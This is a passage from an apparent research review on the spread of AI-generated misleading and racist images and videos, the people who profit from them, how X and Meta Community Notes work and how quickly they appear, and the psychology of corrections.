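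Other features of a post mattered more than its origin. Misleading posts with a negative tone got 26.5% more reposts than neutral ones, and posts with a video got 46% more than posts with no image or video. An angry video therefore has an advantage on X whatever group it shows, so attributing a racist clip's reach to racism requires first accounting for the effects of tone and video.

Credibility did not explain the spread either. Drolsbach and colleagues had the language model rate how plausible each post would seem to a general audience. It gave the lowest rating to 77% of the AI-generated posts and 61.5% of the others, and posts with that rating tended to attract more likes and impressions than more plausible ones. But plausibility to a general audience is the wrong measure for a stereotyped clip, which can spread even if only part of the audience finds it believable.

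Chrysidis and colleagues extended the record to January 2026, after the release of Sora 2. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, gathered more than 150,000 posts whose images or videos Community Notes contributors had described as misleading. They counted a post as viral if it was in the top 1% for its month by reposts, likes and replies added together. They then compared each category's share of viral posts with its share of all the posts:

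V = share among viral posts ÷ share among all posts

A V of 1 means that a category's share of viral misleading posts equals its share of all misleading posts. AI-generated images averaged 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25. A category with 16% of the misleading images and a V of 1.56 would supply about 25% of the viral ones. Real images and videos with false captions were still far more common than AI-generated ones, but they were slightly under-represented among viral posts, at 0.91 for images and 0.97 for videos.

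A combined count of likes, reposts and replies mostly reflects likes, which are much more numerous. The data of Drolsbach and colleagues included 823 million likes and 115 million reposts. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated posts drew relatively more likes, while miscaptioned footage drew relatively more reposts and replies. So AI fakes attract approval more readily than they start chains of sharing or arguments.

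Both studies compare misleading posts only with other misleading posts, and include only those that someone annotated. A fake that hardly anyone saw is unlikely to have a note. To find out how far synthetic images spread compared with everything else on a platform, researchers have to collect posts whether or not users have flagged them.

For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) collected 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, around election day, and ran a detector for AI-generated images on them. In a hand-checked sample, the detector correctly identified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fake ones, so the true number of fakes was probably somewhat higher than the detector's count. They use "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including jokes and artwork.

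By that measure, 5.9% of the images were deepfakes. They made up 9.2% of the images posted by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those posted by left-leaning accounts. Much of this gap reflects the platforms people use. More than half of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where deepfakes were rare. On X alone, the figures were 9.7% for right-leaning accounts and 6.5% for left-leaning ones.

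Deepfakes were 7.9% of the images on X but received 0.5% of the views, and the politically harmful ones received 0.1%. When the researchers had a model sort the deepfakes by apparent purpose, images that targeted identity groups, which they labelled "hate", were among the least viewed, along with defamatory ones. Realistic fabrications that resembled news pictures received more views than most of the other political categories.

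The hate category is the closest these field studies come to content that confirms prejudice, and its low views are weak evidence against the idea that such content spreads unusually well. The accounts that posted most deepfakes had small followings, and the comparison of views did not adjust for that. The study covered only still images over six days, months before Sora 2 was released. It also recorded total views, so a picture that was very popular among a few hundred hostile users would still have a low count.

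The Canadian result is consistent with the two studies of Community Notes, because AI fakes can spread further than other misleading posts and still spread much less than ordinary pictures from accounts with many followers.

Accounts with many followers can also make a fake spread widely. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who owns X, shared an AI-generated picture of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which received more than 1.7 million views. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analysed 112 AI-related fakes, including this picture, that the fact-checking charity Full Fact had investigated between January 2025 and March 2026, and found that 22 had at least a million views each. That proportion is a poor guide to fakes in general, because fact-checkers prefer to check claims that have already spread widely.

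Reach was also a poor guide to harm. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that more than half of the items with over a million views had little or no potential to cause a specific harm, often because believing them had no consequences. A fake video of a Conservative member of parliament defecting to another party had only about 2,000 views but came up at Prime Minister's Questions.

### Why people pass things on

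In an experiment reported in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), the match between a headline's politics and the participant's had no significant overall effect on willingness to share. Moderates preferred neutral headlines. Liberals rated headlines from their own side as slightly less shareable than neutral ones, and conservatives showed no significant difference. The experiment measured stated intentions to share political headlines, so the results may not hold for what people actually do with an infuriating video about a group they dislike.

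How people expect their friends to react may matter more. In *Perceived community alignment increases information sharing* (2023), participants said how likely they were to share various articles, and how confident they were that their friends on social media would see each article as they did. They were more willing to share when they expected agreement. This suggests that a prejudiced person will share a stereotyped clip with like-minded friends, but may watch it without sharing it if most of their friends would object. However, people may instead assume that their friends agree about anything they want to share, which would produce the same pattern.

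The most direct evidence about stereotypes predates generative AI and does not come from online platforms. Kashima, Lyons and Clark (2013), in *The maintenance of cultural stereotypes in the conversational retelling of narratives*, had people pass a story along a chain through conversation. In two experiments with different stories, people emphasised details that fitted a stereotype more than details that contradicted it, and the stories came to confirm the stereotype. Contradictory details sometimes attracted more attention in the conversation, but people were no more likely to pass them on. In related experiments, people told more of the stereotypical details when they believed that most of their group accepted the stereotype.

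That result separates attention from transmission, which view counts cannot do. But it may apply less well to video, because someone retelling a story chooses what to leave out, whereas someone sharing a clip sends all of it.

Emotion may also help such content spread further. *Cognitive biases and emotional triggers make AI-generated images highly deceptive* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study of emotional AI-generated images on Facebook by Márk Miskolczi of Corvinus University of Budapest. The study was a content analysis, not an experiment, and classified 8,922 comments on 146 images from 12 pages. Many commenters sympathised with or congratulated people who did not exist. The most common type of comment was a birthday wish (22%), followed by encouragement (20%) and religious messages (17%).

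Miskolczi suggests that people responded emotionally before they examined the pictures, and that confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's beliefs, played a part. But he inferred these biases from the comments and did not measure sharing. Some of the images about inter-ethnic conflict drew more scepticism or less engagement. On these pages, sentimental pictures of lonely grandparents drew more reactions than pictures of ethnic hostility, though the pages specialised in nostalgia and family life and presumably attracted people who like such content.

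### Repeated exposure

A clip that spreads widely will reach some people more than once. In *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes*, Ahmed, Bee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,070 people (NTU Singapore, *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims*, 2025) in the United States, China and six Southeast Asian countries. Participants saw viral deepfakes of Kim Kardashian, Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. Those who had come across a deepfake before the survey were more likely to believe its claim, for instance that Kardashian manipulates people online for money. The pattern appeared in all eight countries and was stronger among people who got their news mainly from social media.

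Ahmed and colleagues explain this by the *illusory truth effect*, which is people's tendency to rate a statement as more truthful when they have encountered it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies with 31,184 participants. In the typical experiment, researchers choose which statements participants see twice, so participants' earlier beliefs cannot determine what is repeated.

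The survey had no such control, because the participants' own feeds determined who had seen the deepfakes. Repetition may have made viewers believe them. But a recommendation system may also have shown the Kardashian clip mostly to people who already disliked her and would have believed it on first sight. Heavy users of social media may be both more exposed and more trusting for some third reason. People may also report having seen a video that they had not, since a claim that seems plausible can feel familiar. In many countries and for several fakes, people who reported having seen a deepfake before were more likely to believe it, but the survey cannot establish how much of the difference the earlier viewing caused. The experiments make it likely that it caused some.

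The survey also concerned famous individuals. With stereotyped clips, people usually see many different fabrications on one theme, each perhaps only once. They see the same claim about the group each time, attached to a different event. If familiarity affects the group claim too, a hundred short-lived clips about migrants could have as much effect as one that everybody has seen, but the survey did not test this.

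### Who makes the clips and who pays

Such clips keep appearing. In August 2026, Full Fact's *Video of migrant saying he wants money, free house and English woman* (2026) examined footage of a real man in Tunisia that someone had altered to change his words. In September, Full Fact's *Video of ‘asylum seeker’ saying he wants ‘more money and more freedom’* (2026) used an invisible watermark to trace a clip to Google's AI tools. By November, people were sharing a video of an invented march with British and English flags, according to Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026). That month, Lead Stories checked a video of a crowd chanting "Deport" in Gosport, England, even though the caption said it was AI-generated. Real anti-immigration protests had taken place in Gosport.

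Journalists have identified several makers of anti-migrant content, who seem to be motivated more by money than by conviction. *Hate for profit* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, describes 128 Facebook pages and groups run from Sri Lanka, with a combined 1.6 million followers. More than 90% carried content about migration to Britain, which was overwhelmingly hostile. Some pages occasionally posted in favour of immigration, and ISD takes this as a sign that the operators cared about getting reactions, not about the cause.

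Geeth Sooriyapura, the man behind the network, openly chose an audience for its prejudice and made content to suit it. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) reports that he targets old people because "they are the ones who don't like immigrants". Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reports his claim to have earned $300,000 from Facebook pages. He also tells his students that AI-generated videos go viral up to ten times faster than other content, but he sells courses on making them. But his network's most popular post, with 8.3 million views, used images of a real rally. Its most popular AI image, with 123,000 likes, showed soldiers on the cliffs of Dover and no migrants.

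*The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a man in Pakistan who said he earned about $1,500 a month from one Facebook page, Britain Today, which had 192,000 followers. One of its videos depicted Keir Starmer, then prime minister, in Islamic dress, praising "crazy violent Muslim immigrants". The man said that his English was poor and that he had not looked at the videos' content, but the Bureau's reporters doubted that he could have missed the visual clues. On his other accounts he shared verses from the Quran.

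Both men used Meta's Content Monetisation programme, which pays creators according to views and engagement. Under Meta's rules, inflammatory treatment of immigration may earn less or nothing, but ISD found little sign of enforcement. Meta deleted the Britain Today accounts after the Bureau reported them.

Accounts can also earn money through TikTok Shop, usually as a commission of up to 20% on the goods they sell. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found 11 accounts that sold goods this way while posting racist AI-generated videos. One video, with nearly 4 million views, showed a white man telling South Asian people in a small boat that they could land only if they promised to wear deodorant. Its creator sold energy drinks and air-fryer liners. TikTok said that only three of the 11 accounts had made sales.

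Many racist clips are not presented as footage of real events. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* describes TikTok videos, apparently made with Veo 3, in which monkeys stand in for Black people. One about a police chase had 5.3 million views. Nobody could mistake such a scene for news, and the comments show that viewers understood the message and often enjoyed it. These clips express a claim about a group without claiming that an event happened, so a measure of belief in the event would miss them.

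Political figures use the same imagery. Inside Telecom's *AI Models Propagate Racist Stereotypes for Far-Right Disinformation* reports that the British activist Tommy Robinson reposted "London in 2050", which depicts a city that migrants have taken over, and that it drew more than half a million views on X. Martin Sellner in Austria, Sam Van Rooy in Belgium and Silvia Sardone in Italy have shared similar clips. In Britain, two Reform UK politicians shared posts from the Sri Lankan network, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found accounts that appeared to support the party producing many AI fakes. AMES News describes Danny Bones, an AI-generated rapper whose songs complain about mass migration and whose creators, a group called the Node Project, designed him to seem more trustworthy than a politician. The White House also used the sombrero video of Hakeem Jeffries during the shutdown.

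Clips set in 2050 make no claim about a present event, so fact-checkers have little to correct. Politicians who share them also bring an audience that already agrees, and the compounding model predicts the longest chains in such audiences.

### Whether prejudice is the cause

The page operators' behaviour is some evidence that prejudice helps content spread. Operators with no stake in British politics tried different subjects, tracked how each performed and settled on hostility to migrants. But people in the same business post Quran verses, birthday wishes and pictures of neglected grandparents, so prejudice is one profitable subject among several. Reporters looking for hateful pages will also find the successful ones more easily than the many that failed.

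To test whether a clip spreads because it confirms prejudice, researchers would have to control for its other qualities. A clip of a woman boasting that she sells her food stamps is also surprising, infuriating and, to some viewers, funny. Researchers would need a second clip that matched it on these qualities but fitted no stereotype, perhaps the same script with a different speaker. They would have to measure viewers' prejudice beforehand, show the clips at random in a feed that does not adapt to the viewer, and record actual shares. If prejudiced viewers shared the stereotyped clip more than the matched one and other viewers did not, the likely reason would be that it confirmed their prejudice.

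No published study appears to have done this with synthetic media. Kashima and colleagues come closest, because details that fit a stereotype competed with details that contradicted it in the same story, and no algorithm was involved. But they studied how people retell a story, not how they share a finished video. Drolsbach and colleagues adjusted for tone and topic. Both they and the Canadian researchers estimated the politics of people who posted, but neither team measured the attitudes of viewers.

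It is unclear whether matching a stereotype makes content spread more or less. Content that fits a viewer's expectations is less surprising, so if people share what surprises them, they could share it less. Makers may get round this by exaggerating a familiar idea, for example by depicting a woman who receives more than $2,500 worth of food stamps a month.

It is therefore plausible but unproven that a fabrication spreads further because it confirms a prejudice. The experiments on retelling and expected agreement make some effect likely, at least among like-minded people. But the poor reach of hateful images in Canada suggests that the effect is too small to bring most such content to a wide public.

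Making more clips could increase total exposure even if such content spread no further than other content. In the compounding model, the total number of posts is the number of original clips multiplied by 1/(1 − R). Doubling the number of clips therefore doubles total posts, as does raising R from 0.8 to 0.9, and with a video generator it is much easier to make another clip than a more contagious one. Checks involving confirmed or suspected AI made up 24% of Full Fact's output in the period that Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues studied, compared with 8% a year earlier.

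## Whether corrections reach the people who saw the fake

A correction only works on someone who sees it, so Full Fact can check more AI fakes every year without helping the people who believed them. Someone first has to notice the fake, check it and publish the result. A platform then has to show that result to people who watched the clip, which keeps getting views in the meantime.

Full Fact's *Video of England flags hanging from flats* (2026) is a typical fact-check. In the video, people hang flags from their balconies after a housing agency has told a pensioner to take his down. Full Fact judged it fake because of glitches in the sound and wrongly drawn St George's crosses, and published the verdict on its website on 30 November 2026. Someone who had watched the video and scrolled on would learn of the verdict only by looking for it, or if a platform linked it to the video. Likewise,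 Fox News's editor's note could reach only people who opened the food-stamp story after the rewrite.

### How long each step takes

Replies that fact-check misleading posts appear quickly but are easy to miss. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that 99.3% of posts that later got a Community Note had at least one fact-checking reply within two hours of publication. In a comparison group of 100 posts without notes, only 1,382 of 95,024 replies were fact-checks.

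*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites an analysis of the 2022 US midterm elections in which the median professional fact-check came out four days after the false story first appeared.

User-written notes are faster, but other users must rate a note before the platform shows it. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) timed the writing and rating of about 30,000 health notes on X. The median wait was 10.4 hours for someone to write the first note and another 7.2 hours for the ratings to produce a verdict, though most notes never got one.

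Estimates of the average time from a post to its published note vary widely. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025), a review of the system's first four years, cites studies that put it at 15 and 24 hours. Laprevotte gives 26 hours. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026 by the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, quotes an estimate of 65.7 hours. The studies cover different periods and posts, and a few very late notes can raise an average a lot.

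Even by the shortest estimate, notes arrive too late for most viewers, because a post has typically reached 80% of its total audience after 15 hours. Only 13.5% of the notes that contributors eventually rate helpful are in place by the time half of a post's spread is over.

### What Meta, X and TikTok do

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, used to pay fact-checking organisations in the United States to rate posts, and still does in many other countries. When a fact-checker rates a post false, Meta labels it and may show it to fewer people, stop recommending it and refuse it as an advertisement. On 7 January 2025 the company announced that it would replace the US programme with notes written by users. It began testing the notes that March, and three weeks later it published the first ones and closed the paid programme, according to the Buenos Aires Times article *Meta tests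 fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026).

When a post receives a community note, Meta does not reduce its distribution or cut its earnings, the Oversight Board explains. The people in Sri Lanka and Pakistan who ran anti-migrant pages for money would therefore lose income from a note only if it put viewers off. According to Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, the company still removes misinformation likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. A clip of an invented welfare cheat is unlikely to meet either condition.

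But users can write notes on posts where Meta restricted its paid fact-checkers. Meta exempted opinion and politicians' speech from fact-checking, and fact-checkers could not challenge a video's authenticity if it already had one of Meta's AI labels. This matters for stereotyped clips because politicians share them and many have a label that viewers overlook.

When a post receives a note, Meta also alerts people who had already reposted it, commented on it, or rated or requested a note. If the Facebook clip of an invented immigration raid had received a note, alerts to everyone who shared it or commented on it would have gone to about 4,100 people at most, or one for every thousand views. Viewers who believed the clip but didn't interact with it would not have been alerted. LatamChequea (2025), a network of Latin American fact-checkers, considers the ability to reach people who have already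 seen a falsehood the clear strength of the paid programme. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* confirms that Meta had a similar alert for fact-checked posts.

Corrections can also miss people who see copies of the fake. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*, a note appears on the original post and its reshares. But it does not follow a clip that people copy to another platform, as they did with the Atlanta interview.

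It is hard to know how many false posts on Meta's platforms ever get a Community Note. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked and found misleading since April 2025. Only 3.0% of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the paid fact-checking programme and that its notes are newer than X's. Meta could be labelling more posts even though few of the ones AFP checked have notes, because users may annotate different posts.

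Mantzarlis's *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks* (2026) covers 6,519 notes that Meta published in the month before the 2026 midterms. About a quarter were about US politics, and some corrected politicians, but many others offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

Meta cites larger numbers: 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and 200 million people in the United States who saw a note in July (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Mündges argues that such figures are poor evidence of effectiveness. All 200 million could have seen notes on harmless posts, or on falsehoods they had not seen before.

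In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America, aiming to replace paid fact-checking there too. The public cannot see the test notes, and the fact-checkers are still working for now. Meta's Oversight Board wants the company to keep both fact-checking and notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

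X has never had a paid programme on that scale and relies on its notes. Since July 2025 it has also let outside users submit notes written by AI, which adds notes without adding raters, because people still do the rating. According to Laprevotte, X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes created between November 2025 and August 2026, or about 11%. Meta's rate was about 6% in September 2025.

TikTok has piloted a similar feature, called Footnotes. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) points out that neither TikTok nor Meta had published its algorithm or its contributors' ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot measure delays on TikTok, where the Atlanta interview first appeared, as they have on X.

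### How X decides which notes to show

X publishes both the code and the data behind Community Notes. The method dates from the pilot, when the company was still Twitter and the feature was called Birdwatch. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how it works. Contributors rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and the algorithm fits this equation to all the ratings at once:

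predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

The constant μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater intercept i_u is how generous this rater is, and the note intercept i_n is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms in the equation. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the predicted rating when they have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

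The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without any information about their party, and places people who tend to like the same notes close together on a scale. In the United States the scale usually resembles left and right, but it could capture any disagreement that divides the raters.

X shows a note if the note's intercept is at least 0.40, its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. This rule is meant to reward approval that the raters' viewpoints do not explain.

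The following example uses invented numbers. There are two camps of raters, with viewpoints of +1 and −1, and μ and i_u add up to 0.2 for everyone. All 90 raters in the first camp find note A helpful, and all 10 in the second do not. To predict those ratings, the note's two numbers must satisfy:

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

The solution is an intercept of 0.3 and a viewpoint of 0.5. Note A stays hidden, although 90% of its raters found it helpful. The same method gives the results for three other notes:

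| Note | Helpful ratings, camp +1 | Helpful ratings, camp −1 | Share helpful | Viewpoint | Intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | No |
| B | 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 75% | 0.05 | 0.55 | Yes |
| C | 90 of 90 | no raters | 100% | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |
| D | 28 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 55% | 0.01 | 0.35 | No |

Note B is less popular than note A overall, but both camps like it. An earlier version of the system simply required 84% of ratings to be helpful, so it would have shown A and hidden B.

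Note C has no raters from the second camp, so only the first equation remains, and any intercept and viewpoint that add up to 0.8 would predict the ratings perfectly. The algorithm chooses between them by penalizing large values, and the penalty on intercepts (0.15) is five times the penalty on viewpoints (0.03). The total penalty is lowest when the viewpoint is five times the intercept, which gives a viewpoint of 0.67 and an intercept of 0.13, so unanimous approval from one side counts for very little.

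The penalties also hold back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that, under X's current settings, it is as if every note began with about nine extra ratings that pull its intercept towards zero:

intercept = support × k ÷ (k + 9)

Here k is the number of ratings, and support is the average approval that remains after accounting for the other terms in the equation. Note B, with support of 0.55, would reach 0.40 after 24 ratings, while a note with support of 0.45 would need 72.

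Many notes never get the ratings they need to be published. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed every other test and lacked only the required intercept. About a third would have qualified with more ratings of the same kind. But among those old enough to judge, 44% got no further ratings from qualified contributors after their first day. X has since added a second model that can publish notes with fewer ratings, so the equation no longer accounts for every decision.

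### Notes on race and immigration

The equation implies that a note on a divisive subject will usually take longer to appear. If one camp approves of it less, it needs more ratings, and if the camps disagree strongly enough, it will never appear. Consistent with this, Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study which found that accurate notes are less likely to reach "helpful" status the more polarising the content is, and a report that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never became visible to users.

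There is less direct evidence about race and immigration. The Oversight Board describes an analysis of five high-profile accounts that spread false information during the riots after the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England. The accounts' posts had more than 430 million views. Of the 1,060 posts they shared at the height of the riots, one received a note. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* quotes the think tank Demos, which concluded that Community Notes failed to reduce the misinformation that fuelled the crisis, partly because few notes were visible to users.

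One note in 1,060 posts doesn't show that the algorithm was at fault. Some of the posts may have been opinion or accurate news, and the Board's account of the analysis doesn't include how many had a proposed note that raters then blocked. The system is also too slow to keep up with riots, whatever the subject. To isolate the effect of the subject, researchers would have to compare notes on immigration with equally accurate, equally early notes on a less divisive subject.

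Whether a note is published probably depends on the kind of claim it addresses as well as its subject. A note pointing out the Sora watermark on a food-stamp video corrects the claim about the event, and people in both camps can look for the watermark. A note that corrects the claim about the group, for example by pointing out that few recipients commit fraud, may seem biased to one camp however good its sources are. If so, the algorithm will tend to publish notes that correct the claim about the event but leave the stereotype unchallenged. Contributors do get some fakes labelled, including the thousands that Drolsbach and colleagues studied.

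Prejudice can also block a note without any partisan divide. In the example, note D has almost the same approval in both camps, just over half, and remains hidden. A correction about an unpopular minority could fail in this way if many people on both sides dislike the group. Shared prejudice could also help a misleading note. If the two camps argue about taxes but are both hostile to the same minority, the algorithm would treat their approval of a misleading note about that minority as agreement across a divide. The Oversight Board warns that shared prejudice could become the "bridge" in such cases. Its evidence is limited to an example from India submitted by a group of South Asian organisations, and it considers the risk plausible but does not know how common it is.

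Organised raters can also get a note taken down. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a false post about Jacqueline Kennedy that received a note within about three hours. The post's author then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note came down. Other raters may have contributed, so the appeal may not have been the cause. But reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another, and simulations suggest that between 5% and 20% of raters acting together could suppress the notes they target.

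### How much notes reduce sharing

Once a note is visible, people share the post much less. In Twitter's own randomised tests, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts. Later studies compared posts before and after a note appeared, or with similar posts that had none. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one that found nearly 50% fewer reposts and over 30% fewer replies and quotes, and Laprevotte puts the drop in reshares at 45–62%. The effect is larger for posts with images or video, which is encouraging for synthetic media.

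These percentages apply only to what happens after a note appears. If a post has already had 80% of its reposts, halving the rest reduces the total by 10%. The same halving after only 20% would reduce it by 40%. This explains how a note can be so effective on an individual post even though, in another study Laprevotte cites, introducing Community Notes led to only limited reductions in engagement with misinformation across the platform.

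Notes also increase anger in the replies to a post by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%, with larger increases under political posts. Repliers could be angry at the author for misleading people or at the note as interference, and the two would have very different implications for a clip about migrants.

People whose posts are corrected seem to learn little from it. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) paired 36,077 misleading posts that had a visible note with similar posts whose notes never appeared. Users whose notes were visible did not go on to post detectably fewer misleading posts than users whose notes never appeared. That is unsurprising for people who make fabrications for money, since a note on one clip does not stop them from making another.

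### Whether requiring agreement makes notes more trusted

The delay could be worth it if people trust the notes that do appear. Wojcik and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favour one side. A professional correction that arrives within an hour may do little to persuade a viewer who assumes it is partisan.

The researchers, who worked at Twitter, tested the idea in surveys of its users. In December 2021, respondents judged notes chosen by the new algorithm and notes chosen by the 84% rule. Democrats rated the algorithm's choices about three percentage points more helpful. Republicans, the group with the least confidence in fact-checkers, rated them about ten points more helpful. In an April 2022 survey of 15,935 users, 64% found the algorithm's notes helpful. Nearly 80% of Democrats did, compared with close to half of Republicans.

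The result may not carry over fully to racist fabrications. The researchers left out posts that broke Twitter's rules, which would have excluded the most hateful ones, and the December survey covered only 38 notes. They also showed respondents the notes directly, so the surveys measure how people respond to a note once they see it and don't account for the delay before it reaches them.

Some of the trust in notes may come from something other than the agreement rule. Other research that Laprevotte cites found that people trust notes more than a bare warning, largely because notes explain why a post is misleading, which a professional fact-check can also do. The agreement rule can be credited only with the difference of three to ten points between the two ways of choosing notes.

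X might also be able to publish more notes without losing that trust. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when its ratings from both camps are at least as strong as those of several notes X has already published. Applied to past data, this rule added 35,945 notes. Raters whom X had selected at random, and who had not sought out the topic, found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's algorithm had published, with 85.8% and 86.5% of ratings favourable. But the rule would make some manipulation easier, since five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under the current system. It would also save little time. Notes that both methods published appeared only 0.9 hours sooner at the median under the new rule, while the average note arrives about a day after the post.

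## Why a retracted claim keeps influencing judgement

A viewer can understand and remember a correction and still reason as if the fake were real. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*. Most of the evidence for it comes from short written stories about invented events, the best known of which is about a warehouse fire.

### The warehouse fire

In *Memory and Discredited Information*, Johnson and Seifert (1992) adapted an experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. They gave 64 University of Michigan students a booklet of 13 short messages about a fire investigation, one to a page, and the students could not turn back. In the fifth message, the students read that a storage closet contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. In a later message, a police investigator reported that the closet had been empty.

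The students then summarised what they had read, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Ten questions asked for facts from the messages. Ten more required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense and why an insurer might refuse to pay. At the end, the questionnaire asked whether they had noticed a correction.

The question about the insurer doesn't mention paint or gas, so a student who answers that the owners stored gas carelessly is still using the withdrawn cause. If asked directly whether the closet held gas cylinders, the same student would probably answer correctly, because most people remember the correction when asked about it. Indirect questions are also closer to ordinary life. Viewers of the Atlanta interview are more likely to be asked what they think of food stamps than whether the woman in it existed.

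Researchers usually let people answer in their own words. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, point out that a list of possible answers would repeat the withdrawn cause to readers, which could make it more believable through the illusory truth effect. But someone then has to judge every open answer. In their version of the experiment, an answer that blamed exploding gas cylinders counted as using the withdrawn cause, but one that only mentioned a lot of flammable things did not.

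To interpret the answers, researchers need two comparison groups. One reads about the paint and gas and never sees a correction. The other never reads about them at all. If *u*, *c* and *m* are the average number of answers that use the paint and gas among people who saw the claim uncorrected, saw it corrected, or never saw it, then:

correction effect = u − c

persistence = c − m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *u* is 5, *c* is 3 and *m* is 1. Here *m* is above zero because even people who never read about paint and gas sometimes guess at them. The correction effect and the persistence are both 2, so the correction removed half of the claim's influence. In real experiments, people who saw a correction usually use the claim more than people who never read it and less than people who saw it uncorrected, although some experiments find hardly any difference between the corrected and uncorrected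 groups.

Johnson and Seifert also showed some students the correction on the page right after the claim and others near the end of the booklet. If the claim's influence came only from conclusions that readers drew before the correction and failed to revise, the students who were corrected at once should have been influenced less. They used the paint and gas in their answers just as often, so readers must have drawn on the claim after learning it was false.

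### A gap in the account, or a lost tag

Psychologists have two main explanations. According to the gap explanation, which they call model-updating, readers build an account of events as they read, adding their own inferences. In the fire story, paint and gas explain the fire, the fumes and the explosions. When the investigator withdraws the claim about paint and gas, readers no longer have an explanation for any of the three. They prefer a complete account that is partly wrong to a correct one that leaves the cause unexplained, so they keep the old cause or return to it when asked about the cause.

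According to the lost-tag explanation, or retrieval failure, the reader stores both the claim and the correction. A question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, because the two are associated and the idea is familiar. Recalling that the claim was false takes deliberate effort. If the reader is distracted, or the correction has faded from memory, they recall the claim without the tag that marks it as false.

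Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, note that the gap and tag explanations could both be true. The gap explanation predicts that a claim will persist most when it explains the event, and that offering another cause will displace it. The tag explanation instead predicts that a claim will persist most when it is familiar, and that anything that makes the correction easier to recall will weaken its influence.

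Experiments support both the view that a retracted claim persists because it explains an event and the view that it persists because of how people remember it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) cites some in which claims persisted more when they were central to the cause of the event, and others in which they persisted more when they were familiar or when people recalled the correction poorly. Other tests have contradicted one view or the other. Earlier experiments described in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* (Wong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that restating the false claim next to the correction reduced the claim's influence, probably because readers noticed the conflict. If familiarity were the main problem, the repetition should have done harm. The paper's own experiment, which tracked the eyes of 74 readers,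 found that people worked harder on passages that contained a correction and read faster when the correction restated the claim.

If revising an account is demanding, people with better working memory (the capacity to hold and manipulate information for a short time) should be better at it. One study found that they were, but *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation* reports that attempts to replicate the result failed.

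Hey and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the explanations. Their 435 participants read about a waterworks that had shut down because of dead fish. One source blamed a company for dumping toxic chemicals, and another later reported that there was no evidence against it. Each source was either a credible journalist or a less credible blogger. Some participants learned who the source was just before reading its statement, and others learned this afterwards but well before the final questions.

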